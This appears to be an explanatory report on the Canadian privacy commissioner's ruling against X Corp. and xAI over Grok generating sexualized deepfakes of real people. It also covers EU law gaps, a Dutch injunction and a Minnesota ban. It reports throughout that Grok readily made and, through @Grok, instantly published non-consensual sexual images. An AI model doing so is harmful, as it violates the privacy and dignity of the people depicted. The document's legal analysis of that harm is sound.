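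In considering whether the use was appropriate, the commissioner accepted that the companies had a legitimate business interest in offering an image editor, but not one that could make sexualized deepfakes of people who hadn't agreed to them. Both companies said they had never intended to make such images. He found that they could have built strong safeguards before the launch and offered much the same product at a comparable cost, though he gave no figures. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama had all declined the requests that Reuters' reporters tried in January, so effective safeguards were evidently possible.

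The commissioner conceded that checking consent might be impractical on a social network or a free chatbot, but said the companies had created that difficulty themselves by how they designed and released the product. If they couldn't verify consent, they had to stop Grok from making the pictures. In practice, the ruling calls for a block on sexualized edits of real people more than for a consent form. Such a block would also stop a performer from getting a sexualized edit of herself, which the companies' terms didn't seem to forbid.

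### What the privacy assessments missed

A privacy impact assessment is an organization's own study of how a product could affect people's privacy, ideally finished before launch. Both companies had done one, but neither assessment properly covered the product people were using that winter.

X Corp. had assessed only Aurora, Grok's earlier image model. It didn't update the assessment to include Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after xAI switched models and more than two months after the surge. Until then, the assessment left out the fact that Grok Imagine preserved faces better than Aurora, a change that directly affected privacy.

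The updated assessment said the events of late December proved "the effectiveness of this incident response protocol", but did not explain what the protocol involved. The commissioner disagreed that X Corp.'s response to the abuse had been effective, partly because of the delay before the first technical restrictions.

xAI had assessed Grok as a whole, and had recognized that people could use it to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its existing safeguards, its remedy was to limit how many requests someone could make without logging in. xAI reasoned that abusers would then have to use an account, which it could ban.

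That measure could not stop abuse through @Grok, because anyone who tagged it was already using an X account. It also relied on there being only a few bad actors to identify and remove. The commissioner noted that xAI hadn't considered that large numbers of users might make sexualized deepfakes if the safeguards failed, and had rated their periodic generation a "low" risk. Many of the requests at New Year came from people copying what they had just seen others do, and banning that many accounts one at a time is slow.

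The ruling doesn't mention a separate assessment of the Edit image button by either company. Such an assessment might have led them to ask whether people should be able to edit a stranger's photograph at all.

### Why the public reply was a different risk

The commissioner accepted xAI's point that @Grok involved no new processing of data, but still thought xAI should have given the account its own privacy assessment. PIPEDA treats disclosing information as separate from collecting or using it, and @Grok changed who saw the result.

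On the private routes, a user can look at a picture and decide not to publish it. With @Grok, nobody can review a picture before it is published, so if the filter fails, the picture is disclosed immediately, even if the user asked for something milder.

The companies' argument about users is also weakest here. xAI runs @Grok and had compared it to any other account on X. If people are responsible for what their accounts post, xAI should be responsible for what @Grok posts. With the Edit image button, the user chose whether to post the finished picture, so the companies could more plausibly say that the user had disclosed it. But the companies would still have collected the photograph and used it to make the new image. The commissioner held both companies accountable for the content generated on their platforms, without dividing responsibility in this way.

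### What the commissioner recommended

The commissioner made five recommendations, and the companies accepted four while disputing his conclusions.

| Recommendation | Deadline | Companies' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies can show that their safeguards are sufficient | Immediately | Refused |
| Set up a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with image tools and other new products | Six months | Accepted, though they said they already had such processes and were refining them |
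| Provide an independent audit of the safeguards on all three routes, with statistics | Every year until the problem is resolved | Accepted |
| Document regular, proactive monitoring for sexualized deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Six months | Accepted |
| Report progress on clearer warnings to users and on better audits and checks before release | Three months | Accepted |

The companies also promised quarterly reports with evidence of how well their safeguards worked. They argued that suspending Grok Imagine was unwarranted, given the protections they had added since January.

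Although a suspension would have taken the tool away from everyone who used it harmlessly, the commissioner had asked for one only until the companies proved that their safeguards worked, and they hadn't done so. X Corp. reported that violations had halved but gave no totals, and xAI supplied no figures for standalone Grok. The companies wrote that the new measures "will improve" their ability to detect abuse, and the commissioner added emphasis to "will" to show that this was a promise about the future.

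He found that the companies had broken the law and had not yet shown that they had fixed the problem, so he classed the complaint as well-founded but not resolved. BetaKit's headline, *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, goes a little further than that finding.

### What has followed in Canada

The commissioner can't order the companies to do any of this, so they could refuse the suspension without any immediate penalty. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), the news release that accompanied the ruling, explains that current law gives him no power to issue orders. It calls for a new law that would let him issue them and impose financial penalties. If the companies' progress doesn't satisfy him, he can go to the Federal Court, a route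 he called "lengthy" and "expensive" in IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

The three-month deadline passed in September, and the six-month deadlines fall around December 11, 2026. Neither the commissioner nor the companies seem to have published any of the promised reports, and the commissioner doesn't appear to have declared the complaint resolved or gone to court. The companies promised the reports to him, so they may have sent them privately. The day before the ruling, the government introduced a bill with new safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots.

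### Foreseeable misuse and the gap in EU law

AI Forensics had argued in January that xAI couldn't excuse itself by saying it hadn't foreseen the abuse. If Grok fulfilled simple requests, users were not exploiting an obscure flaw, and a provider should expect people to use a tool for what it readily does. The Canadian findings make it harder for the companies to blame "adversarial users", because xAI had itself written down sexual exploitation as a possible use, though it hadn't foreseen how many people would take part.

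Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concludes from the ruling that developers may remain accountable for "harmful or foreseeable misuse" of their systems as well as for the uses they intend.

But foreseeability doesn't settle which law applies, and AI Forensics saw a gap in the European Union's rules. The Digital Services Act, which governs platforms such as X, is based on the assumption that harmful content comes from users, so a platform isn't liable for it but must promptly remove illegal material once notified. The AI Act regulates an AI system as a product and focuses on what its developer does before release, not on each picture the system later makes. Neither law fits @Grok well, because it creates a picture and also publishes it on a platform with the same owner.

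The Digital Services Act covers X, but AI Forensics also pointed out that it didn't cover Grok's own website and apps. The Edit image button took X users to that website. The organization warned that pressure on X could leave the same abilities available on Grok.com. In mid-January, reporters could still make pictures there that @Grok was supposed to refuse. AI Forensics recommended making developers jointly responsible for the risks when they build their models into large platforms.

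Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, thinks existing law already reaches further than that. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service, and she argues that Grok is either part of that service or a related system that X had to include in the assessment. The button supports her reading, since X put a direct link to Grok on its users' pictures. Yet X has produced three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, and in one of them it classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". xAI had given sexualized deepfakes almost the same rating in its privacy assessment.

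The European Commission could settle whether X had to assess Grok, but it had not reached a decision in its investigation by December 3, 2026. Ofcom, the British regulator, also had an open case when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) in October.

### The Amsterdam court's answer

The Amsterdam District Court (2026) had already ruled on the companies' argument when it issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. Offlimits, a foundation that fights online sexual abuse, had sued xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) describes the case as one of the first in which a judge considered xAI's responsibility for such a tool.

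The companies told the court that they shared Offlimits' aims and had already taken effective measures. But on March 9, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him in a sexualized setting, and the companies didn't dispute that Grok made it without checking whether he had consented. That same day, the companies' lawyers wrote that they categorically rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted such images. The companies also said that a complete guarantee was technically impossible, which the judge found inconsistent with their claim that Grok could not make CSAM.

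The judge only had to decide whether there was reasonable doubt that the safeguards worked. One video generated on the day of the denial was enough to establish that doubt, though it doesn't show how often the safeguards failed. The companies repeated Offlimits' requests and reported that Grok on X refused them, but this didn't remove the doubt.

They also argued that the user makes the picture and "uses Grok as a tool". The judge replied that an injunction didn't depend on whether xAI was liable for the images. The judge reasoned that xAI controlled what Grok could do, so it was the right party to prevent unlawful pictures, whoever else might be to blame. Golunova (2026) similarly concludes in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that X and xAI must prevent unlawful output even though other people write the requests.

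The Dutch ruling is narrower than the Canadian one. Dufresne found that the companies themselves had collected, used and disclosed people's information without consent, while the Dutch judge left their liability open and asked who could stop the harm. The judge therefore didn't have to decide the difficult question of who "made" an image that needed both a user's request and a company's model. This approach can't establish who should compensate the people shown, but Offlimits hadn't asked for damages.

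The court prohibited xAI from making or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from making or distributing child sexual abuse material there. It also barred the two X companies from offering Grok on the platform while Grok violated the orders that applied to them. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for each day it fails to comply, up to €10 million.

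The judge noted that the "Edit image" button led from X to Grok and that a "Share on X" button in Grok led back. The judge relied on this ease of moving between the services when extending the order to X. The ruling repeats the mistaken date of December 29 for Musk's announcement, but the order doesn't depend on it. The judge also didn't have to decide how many of the pictures came from the button and how many from @Grok.

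In the United States, a Minnesota law puts the duty on companies directly. Since August 1, the state has banned apps and websites that let users make non-consensual sexualized images, with fines of up to $500,000 for the companies behind them, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Federal judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request to block the law. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, quotes the judge's view that banning companies from providing such tools was "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology". The decision is preliminary and concerns the Minnesota law, not what xAI did in December 2025.
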